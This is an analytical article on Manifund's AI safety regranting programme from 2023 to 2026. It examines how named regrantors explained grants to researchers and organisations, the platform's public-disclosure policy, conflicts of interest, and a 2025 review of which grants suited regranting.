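# Manifund regrantors' public grant writeups: how AI safety funders explained their choice of researchers, 2023 to 2026

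## The 2023 launch and the decision to publish every reason

Manifund is an online charity platform, run by the American non-profit Manifold for Charity, where donors and chosen experts fund projects. Many of these projects are in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. Since 2023 Manifund has offered regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to a chosen individual, the regrantor, who alone decides which projects to fund. Manifund publishes the regrantor's explanation of each grant, called a writeup, alongside the proposal. Funders of AI safety research rarely explain their decisions publicly under their own names, so the writeups are an unusual record of how specialists in a small field judge one another.

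The model came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) argued that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, and that people with their own networks and expertise may. The fund started with 21 regrantors, typically with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars, and offered to pay them according to the quality and volume of their grants. Staff screened recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest but left regrantors responsible for the search, the conversations with applicants and the quality of the work. The fund did not publish the list of regrantors. The experiment ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

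Manifund revived the model with far less money and the opposite policy on disclosure. By Manifund's figures, it had about $2 million for six months, compared with the roughly $100 million the Future Fund had distributed in the same length of time. An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million, and smaller grants came from funders in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Fourteen regrantors, all unpaid, received between $50,000 and $400,000 each to distribute. The donor nominated those who received $400,000, and Manifund's staff chose those who received $50,000. Manifund did not require grantmaking experience and thought it might even prefer newcomers, reasoning that senior grantmakers could already find money for the projects they liked.

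### One grant from proposal to payment

Regrantors could choose among proposals that applicants had posted on the site or write one on someone's behalf. Rachel Weinberg, who built the site and held one of the $50,000 budgets, wrote the proposal for *Medical Expenses for CHAI PhD Student*, one of Manifund's first regrants. The student worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, on a low stipend that did not cover health costs. Weinberg had found the request through the Nonlinear Network, which shares applications with many funders.

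The proposal listed costs in the order a partial grant should cover them: $15,000 of medical expenses, a $10,000 buffer, $9,000 mainly for time-saving help such as a personal assistant, and $9,600 for tax on the grant. According to the proposal, without the money the student would probably spend a few months on an internship in technology or finance instead of safety research. Funders call the difference a grant makes, compared with what would have happened without it, its counterfactual value.

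Weinberg then filled in the writeup form, which has four headings. Under "Main points in favor of this grant" she said she had no strong views of her own on technical research directions, so she relied on signals: a top doctoral programme, papers with respected co-authors, and office hours for newcomers that the careers charity 80,000 Hours had begun to fund. She also called $13,000 good value for raising the student's productivity by about 5 per cent for a year. That holds only if a year of the student's research is worth more than $260,000. Weinberg thought the work was easily worth a six-figure salary and probably a seven-figure one, but she did not explain how she arrived at the 5 per cent.

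She wrote "None really" under "Donor's main reservations". She explained under "Process for deciding amount" that she had first offered $10,000. The two then discussed the downsides of publicity for the student and settled on $13,000 because the grant and the student's identity would be public. She listed no conflicts of interest.

Evan Hubinger, a regrantor who works on safety research at the AI company Anthropic, later added $10,000. He had no strong opinion of the research either, but thought it was clearly relevant and that the medical costs were cheap to cover. He was less confident that an assistant would be worth the money, which was a more useful reservation than Weinberg's. Another regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, commented that he thought the idea was very good but had not funded it because there were things he wanted to fund more.

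Manifund made its own checks after a regrantor chose a grant and before it paid the money. Under Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, the recipient signs an agreement to use the money for charitable purposes, to stay out of political campaigns and, in almost all cases, not to lobby. Staff then review the grant for legality, public benefit and fit with the charity's mission. Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason but strongly defers to regrantors' judgement, though it looks more closely at grants they make to their own projects. None of these steps requires a second opinion on the quality of the research, so a regrant can go through on one person's assessment of merit, which appears in the writeup.

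After approval, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. For the medical grant, Manifund's account records show deposits of $13,043 and later $10,000, both withdrawn. After the roughly 22 per cent tax that Weinberg had allowed for, about $18,000 remained, enough to cover the expected medical expenses and about $3,000 of the buffer.

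### The case for publicity and the objections at launch

Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the writeup. It says this lets outsiders comment, makes regrantors answer for their decisions, and gives each one a track record. The track record matters most to regranting, because a donor who delegates a budget needs a way to decide whom to trust with the next one. Manifund (2025) later added that recipients can show a respected researcher's public support to other funders and potential hires.

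The policy had an exception from the start. Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply instead to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small, early-stage grants; the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations for the investor Jaan Tallinn; or Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The public record therefore leaves out many of the cases where a funder's reasoning would be most delicate.

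Some readers of the launch post thought the exception did not go far enough. Ozzie Gooen, who had worked with LTFF, suggested showing certain details only to donors, and cited the medical grant. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would stay private apart from dangerous information such as bomb-making techniques. He added that Manifund was one small funder among several, and put the chance that it would change course within a year at perhaps 30 per cent. Another commenter under Manifund's post argued that even if everyone in the field should see a grant, a stranger who searches for the grantee's name need not find it, and that the policy exposes a person with a rare name far more than a John Smith. Chen's principle does not settle this, since a page can be open to the field without appearing in searches for a name, and the extra $3,000 compensated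 the student for the exposure without reducing it.

Manifund eventually allowed a pseudonym in *Funding researcher on frontier AI governance inclusive of global majority*, which concerns a doctoral student identified only as H. Chen wrote that Manifund generally preferred not to hide identities, but that he had corroborated the details and found a pseudonym reasonable in this situation. He also wondered about charging 20 per cent on such grants, instead of the standard 5, to cover the extra work. Manifund still published the case for funding H.

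A second dispute concerned conflicts of interest. Manifund itself had given Chen and Weinberg, who are married, budgets of $50,000 each. An anonymous commenter asked whether Manifund was picking regrantors from among people it knew, and pointed to Weinberg's lack of experience. Chen answered that they had to make grants to build a good site for grantmakers, and that staff at other EA funders make grants too. Weinberg agreed that nobody would hire her as a grantmaker elsewhere and said she had not wanted the role at first. She said the role had led to improvements to the site, including better questions on the writeup form, and that Manifund had told its main donor about the arrangement in advance. A critic replied that $10,000 would have tested the site almost as well. Chen countered that $10,000 amounts to a single grant, covering a month or two of salary.

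The strongest part of Manifund's defence was that it had told the donor, whose money it was. The need to test the site justifies some budget, but it is a weak argument for any particular amount. The writeup form does not help much either. Regrantors can declare ties to a recipient under its fourth heading, but the commenter was worried about ties between a regrantor and the organisation that appoints regrantors and screens their grants. Weinberg's own employer screened the medical grant.

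A commenter noted how few of the 14 regrantors seemed to come from outside the usual centres. The case for regranting rests on reaching people whom large funders miss, but if regrantors find projects through personal networks, those with overlapping networks will find the same projects. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America, that this had basically no effect on what he funded, and that variety of knowledge and approach was what counted. Manifund's team largely accepted the criticism, conceding that the cohort was heavily concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the team worked, and did not even have much British representation. By 2025 Manifund listed geographic coverage among its criteria for choosing regrantors, with Washington, London and China beside the Bay Area.

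Gooen also questioned whether one person should decide. At LTFF, several managers scored a proposal, and the fund supported it if the average was high enough. Chen thought that sensible for large grants, perhaps above $100,000, but preferred speed for grants under about $20,000. Manifund later argued that letting one person decide encourages speculative grants that a committee would turn down. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because LTFF had a general policy of leaning towards funding when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), a report on LTFF's grants, describes this policy and gives the example of a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites, which passed a vote although two of the managers who had examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's bar. LTFF's process recorded that doubt, whereas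 on Manifund other experts' objections appear only if they choose to comment.

### How much other funders disclose

In 2025 Manifund claimed to give more detail per grant than every other AI safety grantmaker. The claim holds easily against the two largest sources of comparison. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommendations in a table that gives the amount, the receiving charity and a purpose, which is nearly always "General support". Three of the twelve evaluators chose to remain anonymous. The table also splits each sum between groups of evaluators, but the split is hard to interpret. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, one group recommended $1,561,000 and another $46,000, which could mean that they disagreed about the institute or only that they shared out the funding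 between them. For *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside reader went through the websites of 89 recommended organisations just to sort them by field.

Coefficient Giving publishes database entries for the vast majority of its grants, usually within a few months, and withholds a few for reasons such as safety or privacy. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it also produced a page with a brief summary for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes how communications staff, rather than the decision-maker, drafted the text, the grant's investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes saw it before publication.

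The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were publishing long, signed explanations of their grants four years before Manifund launched regranting. In its first round of 2019, the fund recommended $923,150 in grants, and the manager most in favor of each grant explained it. Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, wrote the longest entries. He tried to give his real reasons and biggest hesitations, and he explained far more than either writeup on the medical grant does. He recommended a grant to a doctoral student who was studying how to limit an AI system's side effects, though he doubted this line of research would achieve much. He valued the way the student worked, but said he probably would not have recommended the grant without endorsements from researchers he trusted. He also split the case for giving mathematics olympiad contestants copies of a Harry Potter fan novel into three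 questions, and judged the team's competence to be the weakest part.

The practice took a lot of time. For a later round, Habryka apologised that the managers had run short of time and offered a plain list with short explanations. EA Funds, which housed LTFF, also let recipients opt out of public reports (*Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*). In the report for 2023–24, Linchuan Zhang, the main author, and his colleagues explained six of 141 grants in detail and warned that the six were probably not representative. Another 25 recipients had asked for anonymity, and 13 wanted no public report at all. Zhang had come to suspect that some people asked for anonymity merely because having a public funding source can be annoying. He found this understandable in each case but bad for the field's shared knowledge, though a colleague disagreed.

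Manifund's claim is therefore fair about coverage in 2025. Under its rule, ordinary small grants come with a proposal, a named decision-maker and some stated reasons, whereas LTFF explained only a selection of its grants. The claim is much weaker on depth. Hubinger's entry on the medical grant is a few sentences long, while LTFF's six entries included disagreements between managers and, for several grants, what the work had led to.

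The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says the fund's managers did not pass the name on because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team should earn its own. The successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, promises a public database and quarterly reports with representative writeups, the first due before the end of 2026. Most of LTFF's remaining money was to go to existing applicants and through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share evaluators. To join, funders must be trusted to keep necessary confidences, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

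## How regrantors judged researchers in the first grants, 2023 to 2024

In many writeups from 2023 and 2024, regrantors wrote more about the applicant than about the research. They considered the applicant's past work, which trusted experts vouched for the applicant, how the applicant came across in a call, and what they privately knew of the applicant. They also considered the cost, whether the applicant had a mentor, and whether someone else would pay. A funder can use all of these criteria without being able to assess the research idea, and several regrantors admitted that they could not.

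Marcus Abramovitch left the fullest set of examples. He ran a cryptocurrency trading fund and had been a professional poker player and a doctoral student in chemistry. On his profile, he calls himself a very good judge of people and says he would fund a capable person in his network even if he didn't know enough to assess their research. He gave half of his initial $50,000 to one researcher.

### The $25,000 grant to Joseph Bloom

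Joseph Bloom wanted to work independently on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what it computes internally. Abramovitch listed six points in Bloom's favour. The first was an endorsement from Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who had made Bloom his top choice in the Nonlinear Network and said that many people wanted to hire him.

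The next four points are about Bloom's record. He maintained TransformerLens, which Abramovitch called the top software package in the field, and he taught at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers. Bloom described his ARENA role slightly differently, as leading its career development programme. He had also written two posts that Abramovitch thought really good, and Anthropic had listed his work in its May 2023 update. Most of these claims were easy to check. Only the sixth point is about the proposed research, which Abramovitch called a natural progression from Bloom's earlier work.

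Nanda's remark about hiring is good evidence of Bloom's ability, but if other teams would have employed him, the grant's counterfactual value was only the difference between what he would achieve alone and what he would achieve with them. Abramovitch had one related reservation, wondering whether Bloom might get better mentorship on an established team. He later commented that Bloom had earned the right to choose his own direction, which does not address the mentorship concern. Bloom did find a mentor during the grant. He wrote in his Manifund progress report that he was working under Nanda at MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors.

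Abramovitch thought the project deserved at least $110,000, and gave what he felt his budget allowed. Dylan Mavrides, a private donor, added $25,000, which brought the project to its minimum funding. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports this donation and announces an extra $50,000 each for Abramovitch and Hubinger, in recognition of their "excellent regrants". The research had barely begun, so Manifund was rewarding their choices and their effort in finding projects.

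### Thiergart, Kunvar and Apollo

Abramovitch relied much more on his impression of the person when he gave Lisa Thiergart $15,000, which Hubinger matched. Thiergart and David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, wanted to combine brain-computer interfaces with activation steering, which changes a language model's output by altering its internal signals. Abramovitch said he was not a good judge of whether this was worth doing and called the grant "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". He had interviewed Thiergart and found her smart and articulate. She also wanted to lead projects, and he thought the field lacked people with management experience.

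He gave weight to how clearly she explained why the project was a good idea. But a listener who cannot judge the project has trouble telling whether a clear explanation is correct, so the interview was better evidence of her ability to manage people and win support. To judge the research itself, he relied on Dalrymple's reputation and on reviewers in the Nonlinear Network, who he said had given great feedback on funding her. He did not report what they thought of the method.

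Abramovitch gave $8,500 to Kunvar, an independent researcher he already knew, to study language models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal signals into parts that people can interpret. His main reason was that many conversations had convinced him that Kunvar was very smart. He doubted that other funders would see this as easily, so he considered himself "pretty uniquely able to make this grant". Readers can't check this judgment, and Abramovitch gave no example of what had impressed him. The grant's low cost was a better argument. It covered only computing and a very low salary, and he expected that, if the project succeeded, it would produce about ten times as much research per dollar as most proposals he saw.

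Apollo Research was a new London organisation that planned to study deception in AI systems. It received $310,000, Manifund's largest regrant at the time, after Abramovitch, Hubinger and Tristan Hume coordinated their support. Abramovitch thought several members of the team could work at top AI companies, and said Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, passed his test of talent and character. He also argued that deception was a tractable problem and perhaps the most important one, and that within four years Apollo might be able to use more than $20 million a year. Yet he gave only $9,999 himself, having already committed $40,000 to Bloom and Thiergart.

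Hume, who worked at Anthropic, had better evidence about the founders. He had met Hobbhahn and his colleague Lee Sharkey too, but he could also point to specialists who had used their results. He wrote that the two had published work that contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. In a Manifund comment supporting MATS, he added that Hobbhahn's research there had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. He also thought that Apollo's research suited a group outside the major companies because it needed little computing power, and that a London office could hire people who would struggle to get American visas.

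Abramovitch could not understand why the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Open Philanthropy had not covered Apollo's whole budget. A funder in his position has to consider adverse selection, the risk that a project still needs money because better-informed funders have turned it down. He guessed that the large funders were afraid of seeding another company that would speed up AI, or were saving their money and letting others pay. Another regrantor, Joel Becker (commenting as joel bkr), called it a bad sign that over 30 per cent of Manifund's funding had gone to MATS, Apollo and the Long-Term Future Fund, because he did not think those three especially benefited from regranting.

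### Three regrantors consider Lawrence Chan

Lawrence Chan had left a job evaluating AI models to look for neglected research directions on his own. He asked for $30,000, enough for three months. In his Manifund proposal, *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment*, he said his main concern was the low productivity of most independent researchers. He said he had succeeded at working this way before, had arranged for MATS staff to hold him accountable, and would find collaborators.

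Becker skimmed the proposal and looked no further, because it resembled projects that other regrantors would fund without him. He invited Chan to come back if nobody had made an offer in two to four weeks. Hubinger gave $25,000 and would have given the full amount if his budget had not been running low. He was normally sceptical of fully independent work, but he thought Chan had a solid track record and exciting ideas, and someone he trusted had recommended the grant. He warned that little of value might come of it beyond keeping Chan learning and working.

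Nanda then wrote that Chan was great and very experienced, and that he trusted Chan's judgement. Abramovitch paid the last $4,800, citing both endorsements. Abramovitch had also met Chan briefly and been impressed, but called this a minor factor.

These opinions were not independent. Nanda had worked with Chan on a research project, as the proposal mentions, so he knew Chan's work well but was hardly neutral. Hubinger relied partly on a recommender he did not name. Abramovitch relied mainly on Nanda and Hubinger, and he trusted Nanda because Nanda's endorsement of Bloom had "worked out fantastically". That was a single case, only months old, and Bloom's own account of those months was much more modest. Deferring was still a sensible way to decide about $4,800, since a fresh investigation could easily have taken more effort than it was worth. But counting each supporter as a separate assessment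 would overstate how closely the regrantors had examined Chan's plan.

Abramovitch also seems to have borrowed Hubinger's wording. Both wrote that "independent alignment work without any mentorship doesn't have a fantastic track record", Hubinger about Chan and Abramovitch about Kunvar. Abramovitch paid Kunvar before he paid Chan, but he posted his reasons for the Kunvar grant after citing Hubinger's endorsement of Chan. He had already expressed a similar doubt in his own words when discussing Apollo, so he probably did not take the opinion from Hubinger. The timing matters more, because he wrote the reservation after paying Kunvar, which makes it weak evidence of what he considered before making the grant.

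### Abramovitch's rule about independent researchers

In his comments on Apollo, Abramovitch urged funders to be wary of independent researchers until organisations like Apollo were fully funded, "with rare exceptions". On his profile he says he would rather fund a group building refuges on islands than someone doing research on a laptop for a year. His account lists these grants for 2023:

| Project | Amount | Led by individuals |
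|---|---:|---|
| Joseph Bloom's interpretability research | $25,000 | Yes |
| Experiments on public messaging | $16,650 | No |
| Lisa Thiergart's steering project | $15,000 | Yes |
| Developmental interpretability (later Timaeus) | $10,000 | No |
| Apollo Research | $9,999 | No |
| Forecasts of AI policies | $9,000 | No |
| Kunvar's interpretability research | $8,500 | Yes |
| Lawrence Chan's research | $4,800 | Yes |
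| **Total** | **$98,949** | **$53,300** |

More than half of the money went to projects led by individuals, but this conflicts with Abramovitch's warning less than it appears to, because he gave the warning after funding Bloom and Thiergart. Of the $58,949 he spent afterwards, only $13,300, or 23 per cent, went to Kunvar and Chan. Thiergart also had a job elsewhere and a well-known partner, so she was not a typical independent researcher.

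Still, his exceptions were not rare. Abramovitch and Hubinger both began with a general doubt about independent work and set it aside when an applicant had a strong record, a trusted endorser or a personal connection. Anyone likely to get a grant has at least one of these, so the doubt may have decided few cases. It probably mattered more for applicants who had none, but regrantors did not have to explain the grants they never made. A possible example is an applicant who asked for money to move into AI policy. Abramovitch suggested a six-month loan and asked for a reference they might have in common or her connection to the effective altruism community. His account shows no grant to her.

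He made a similar exception for forecasting, a field he thought received about ten times too much money. He gave $9,000 to a project estimating the effects of AI policies because it was cheap and the results might be useful for decisions. The amount he gave to the messaging experiments was all he had left in his account. He did not know that team and relied on recommendations from people he trusted.

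### Timaeus and the wait for another funder

The group that became Timaeus asked for money for a six-month project, *Scoping Developmental Interpretability*. The researchers wanted to find out whether sudden changes during a neural network's training explain how its internal structure forms. In their Manifund proposal, they said they had applied to SFF and another funder, Lightspeed, but had not yet secured any money.

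A regrantor who liked the project therefore had a reason to wait. If SFF funded it, the regrantor could spend the money elsewhere. But if every funder reasons this way, a project they all like may get nothing, or start months late. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls this "funder chicken" and says it makes fundraising a slog.

Rachel Weinberg tried to break the deadlock by offering to add 10 per cent to whatever other regrantors gave. She had also considered a dominance assurance contract, which promises contributors a bonus if a project misses its funding target. Hubinger took up her offer and became the main funder. He had mentored the team's leader, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) calls this kind of private knowledge the "sweet spot for regranting".

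Abramovitch added $10,000 to help the project pass a $125,000 threshold. He admitted he was not equipped to judge singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the proposal, but he liked the team's low cost and Hoogland's clear reasoning. He also disclosed that he might hire one of the team as a consultant, and noted that funding the project probably worked against his own interest. Kidd, the co-director of MATS, gave $20,000. The four regrantors contributed $143,200 in total, about 80 per cent of it from Hubinger and Weinberg.

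Manifund later said that Weinberg and Kidd had added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement, but in its 2023 account, Weinberg made her offer first. Both accounts can be true if she paid after he did, but then her interest in the project did not come from him. The agenda also had endorsers outside the programme, including the safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, according to Richardson (2025) in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*.

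The endorsements also seem to have influenced larger funders. Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support had played a significant role in winning later grants, including one from SFF. When Abramovitch heard that SFF had given about $500,000, he ruled out further grants to the project for the time being, apparently because it no longer needed his help.

A small early grant may be too little to start a project. Thiergart could not begin hers with the $30,000 from Abramovitch and Hubinger, and months later the money was still in her account while she decided whether to raise more, change the plan or return the grant.

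### Kidd's case for PIBBSS

Kidd dealt with the same problem in 2024 by giving PIBBSS the minimum it had asked for, $25,000. PIBBSS recruited experienced academics from other fields and helped them apply their skills to AI safety. Kidd's writeup is much longer than Abramovitch's and starts by considering the full range of AI safety research. About half of the technical research at MATS was basic and half applied, which he considered the better mix overall. But AI companies and MATS already supported a lot of applied work, so he saw a case for PIBBSS to concentrate on speculative research that might matter if alignment turned out to be unusually hard.

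Kidd also thought PIBBSS could develop people whom MATS was poorly suited to train. He called them "connectors", researchers who link theory with experiment and sometimes start new lines of work. They often need years to develop, whereas the main MATS programme lasted ten weeks and selected people to suit its mentors. He named three researchers as evidence of PIBBSS's record. He knew and respected its operations director, but did not know its research director very well.

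Kidd worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability. He also admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to leave it to experts, including PIBBSS, yet he had not examined how PIBBSS selected applicants. His argument therefore supports having an organisation of this kind, but does not show that PIBBSS was choosing the right people.

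He acknowledged that his money would make less difference at PIBBSS than in a smaller project, because PIBBSS had a large budget and a track record. He gave the minimum, which left other donors time to consider it, and said he might add more if its fundraising failed.

Kidd explained other amounts just as explicitly. He paid the full cost of a weekend course in Australia because it was cheap, at $459 to $596 per participant, and he knew the local talent better than other funders did. He gave $39,000 for an AI safety textbook, again the minimum. Because his budget had grown fivefold in a year, he asked himself whether the book would have deserved $7,800 from the previous year's budget.

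### Becker's second thoughts

Becker also thought about how his grants would affect other funders. He sometimes made small grants as a credible sign of interest, partly to prevent "funder chicken", where each funder waits for another to pay. He left projects like Chan's to people who could evaluate them with less effort. He told Chan to return after a few weeks, which made waiting less risky because Chan knew what to expect from him.

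Becker later wrote that he had been "pretty wrong" about his advantage as a regrantor. He had run a selective fellowship and expected his unusually large professional network to bring him good candidates. Only one of his eight grants, which totalled $51,000, came from asking that network for recommendations. That grant gave $10,000 to Greg Sadler's organisation. Another gave $7,200 to Robert Long for research on AI consciousness, an opportunity Becker would have known about anyway. According to *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Long had been unsure whether to ask for money at all, and the grant let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Becker dated his grants to 2022, but the programme began in 2023.

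Becker suspected that a network helps mainly through in-person conversations, and he had been unusually isolated that year. His budget was also too small for the most ambitious suggestions, such as persuading someone to start an organisation.

He was happier with his judgement. He said he had been the first donor to nearly all of his projects, and that most later received significant money from others. But he also mentioned regrantors who had deferred to his reasoning. If later funders also deferred to him, their money is poor evidence that he was right.

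Becker thought that publishing his decisions had made him more careful. He felt responsible for whether projects went ahead, had to choose among people without established reputations, and did not want to "look dumb publicly" in front of his peers. His earlier charitable giving began to seem complacent to him, and he planned to replace his recurring donations with larger, less frequent ones that he had thought about more. He had still backed a campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI and a newsletter on China, both of which he considered hard for philanthropists to support, though fear of embarrassment could also push a funder towards safe choices. He was less sure that regranting would work as well with more money. He argued that each regrantor hears of only so many projects, so the early grants look unusually strong and later ones are likely to be worse.

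## Manifund's 2025 review and the grants that followed

In 2025, as Manifund announced a new group of regrantors, it published a review of six earlier grants. Richardson, who had just joined the staff, praised three and argued that the other three were poor fits for regranting. He called the review "low-confidence, hot takes". He looked for early projects that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and that a regrantor was unusually well placed to judge.

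Timaeus met all three tests because Hubinger had mentored its leader. Richardson couldn't assess the mathematics, but he liked the new idea and the detailed plan. He thought the research would be very important if the theory was right. He would consider the grant a success if it showed whether the approach was worth pursuing, a fair standard for a scoping project.

He also praised the $37,000 that Becker and Hubinger gave ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology that two people had been running part-time on $35,000 a year. Richardson was impressed that ChinaTalk covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek long before most Western media did, but nobody could have known in 2023 that it would. Becker's original argument is better evidence of judgement, because readers can assess it without knowing how the grant turned out. He had written that philanthropists avoided China because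 they lacked expertise and feared the politics, and that advertisers could be nervous too.

The third success was a survey of AI safety research in 2024, co-written by Gavin Leech, who asked for between $8,000 and $17,000. Nanda quickly gave $8,000 and Kidd $1,000, Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after seeing Manifund's post about the proposal, and other donors gave $12,000. Richardson liked that a small grant had attracted larger sums. The survey drew about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the 2023 edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Richardson said he would have endorsed the grant even knowing this, but Nanda was less sure it had been a good one.

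### Three poor fits

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark (a standard test of AI ability). The proposal was confidential and gave almost no detail, so other funders could learn little from it. Richardson would have preferred several smaller grants, or at least a second regrantor's support. He also worried that benchmarks help companies train more capable models, and noted that OpenAI had commissioned an earlier benchmark from Epoch.

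Aschenbrenner had said that Epoch had money from elsewhere but none for this project, and Richardson wondered whether Epoch and its funders thought the project less valuable. This was Richardson's weakest argument, because a new pilot would often lack funding of its own, whatever its merits.

Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Safety & Society, a publishing platform planned by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. The platform launched as AI Frontiers, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. Richardson argued that regranting is meant for donors who value Hendrycks's ability to find good work elsewhere, since donors who value his own work can give to his organisation directly.

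Hendrycks disputed the choice of AI Frontiers as an example, saying it was only a couple of weeks old. He said his earlier grant for WMDP, a benchmark that tests AI models for hazardous knowledge, had similar features and more time to prove itself. His reply addressed the project's results, which Richardson had not criticised. But Richardson had allowed that a big success might make the source of the money seem less important, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* later listed the $190,000 WMDP grant among the programme's best.

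Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Richardson feared that its leaders were too inexperienced for the growth they planned, so money alone would not help much. He based this concern on Gleave's comments and SaferAI's proposal, and he praised the proposal's section on how the project might fail as especially helpful. Applicants could become less frank if they see their frankness used as a reason not to fund them.

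Gleave defended the grant, saying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the European Union and that it could not take Open Philanthropy's money. The second point is a strong reply to Richardson, because he favoured projects that Open Philanthropy might miss.

Chen, who added his own comments to the review, stressed that none of the three grants was necessarily bad. He saw a common pattern in which a single, extraordinarily busy regrantor gave at least $100,000 to an established organisation with plenty of money. He wanted regrantors to act more like early investors in people others undervalued.

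Chen then argued against his own list. He said that one large bet is sometimes right, and that a proven organisation may use extra money better than a new one. Most regrants come from a single regrantor, so having only one hardly distinguishes good grants from bad. He added that people are often busy because they are competent. Chen also admitted that famous regrantors help Manifund raise money, which is a reason to appoint them but not evidence that they choose well. He concluded that "it's really hard to say".

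### "Local, small & fast"

Manifund gave its 2025 regrantors a more positive rule: good grants are often "local, small & fast". A local grant comes from the regrantor's own network and goes to something Open Philanthropy does not know about. "Small" refers to the recipient, because an organisation that has raised over $1 million probably has a fundraising team and the attention of large funders. Fast grants cover needs that cannot wait, such as computing, travel or a sudden chance to hire someone. Manifund preferred the grants Hubinger made to people he had mentored at MATS over his grant to MATS itself. It told regrantors not to apply the local test too strictly, because Open Philanthropy sometimes cannot fund a project for reputational reasons, or is wrong about it.

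Manifund took another maxim, "Fund people, not projects", from start-up investing, where the standard advice is to back founders over ideas. Abramovitch had worked this way since 2023. Following both maxims makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid, because the people a regrantor knows best are often former students, colleagues and friends.

### Where the money went

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from spring 2025 to mid-2026, worth about $2.0 million. It rounds most amounts, so these totals are approximate:

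| Size of grant | Number | Total | Share of money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under $10,000 | 82 | $257,000 | 13% |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 60 | $1.23 million | 62% |
| $100,000 or more | 4 | $500,000 | 25% |

Only six grants exceeded $50,000, so regrantors did mostly make small grants. But small grants can go to large organisations, and about a third of the money went to three recipients: Forethought ($365,000), Lyptus Research ($150,000) and Lightcone Infrastructure ($135,000). Of these, only Lyptus clearly fitted the advice.

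Forethought studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. In its proposal, it reported raising $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, five times Manifund's threshold. Two large funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview, had already evaluated it and recommended it to donors. Forethought wanted to hire more researchers, and Manifund had advised leaving that kind of yearly planning to bigger funders. *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is a good argument for funding people whom professionals have not noticed, but it does not apply to Forethought.

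Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven, was also well established, but two of the four regrantors who funded it, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, said it struggled to get money from the usual funders. Gleave had defended SaferAI with the same argument, which fits the exception Manifund had made to its own rule. Mangla disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

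### What regrantors wrote about large and small grants

Some of the largest grants came with short explanations. Ethan Perez gave Forethought $100,000 and wrote two sentences of praise. In the more useful one, he wrote that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research. This is good evidence about Forethought's past work, but not about what another $100,000 would add. Richard Ngo wrote a single sentence to explain a $100,000 grant to Apart Research, which brings new people into AI safety, and cited its hands-on approach.

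Neel Nanda gave Forethought $200,000, more than three times as much as any other grant on his Manifund account. He had asked it to apply, and his writeup explained how he thought its strategic research could do good. Forethought's *Donate* page now quotes him as saying that it "does great work", with a note that the line comes from a longer comment on Manifund. The publicity helped Forethought in the way Manifund had promised, though donors who read only that page don't see his reasoning.

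Nanda was more explicit about his reasoning when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship for people who know about AI but are not used to writing in public. He thought funders had overlooked the project, so there was "not adverse selection in funding this". The organiser, Asterisk Magazine, still got most of its programme funding from Open Philanthropy and said it wanted more varied donors so that its fellows would not seem tied to one organisation. This supports Nanda's view by giving a reason for the gap other than rejection, but it also weakens the grant's counterfactual value, because a funder that has not turned a project down might have been willing to pay for it. He had better evidence of the project's quality. He had discussed the plans with the organiser, had run similar online programmes himself, and knew several people keen to take part whose writing he wanted to see.

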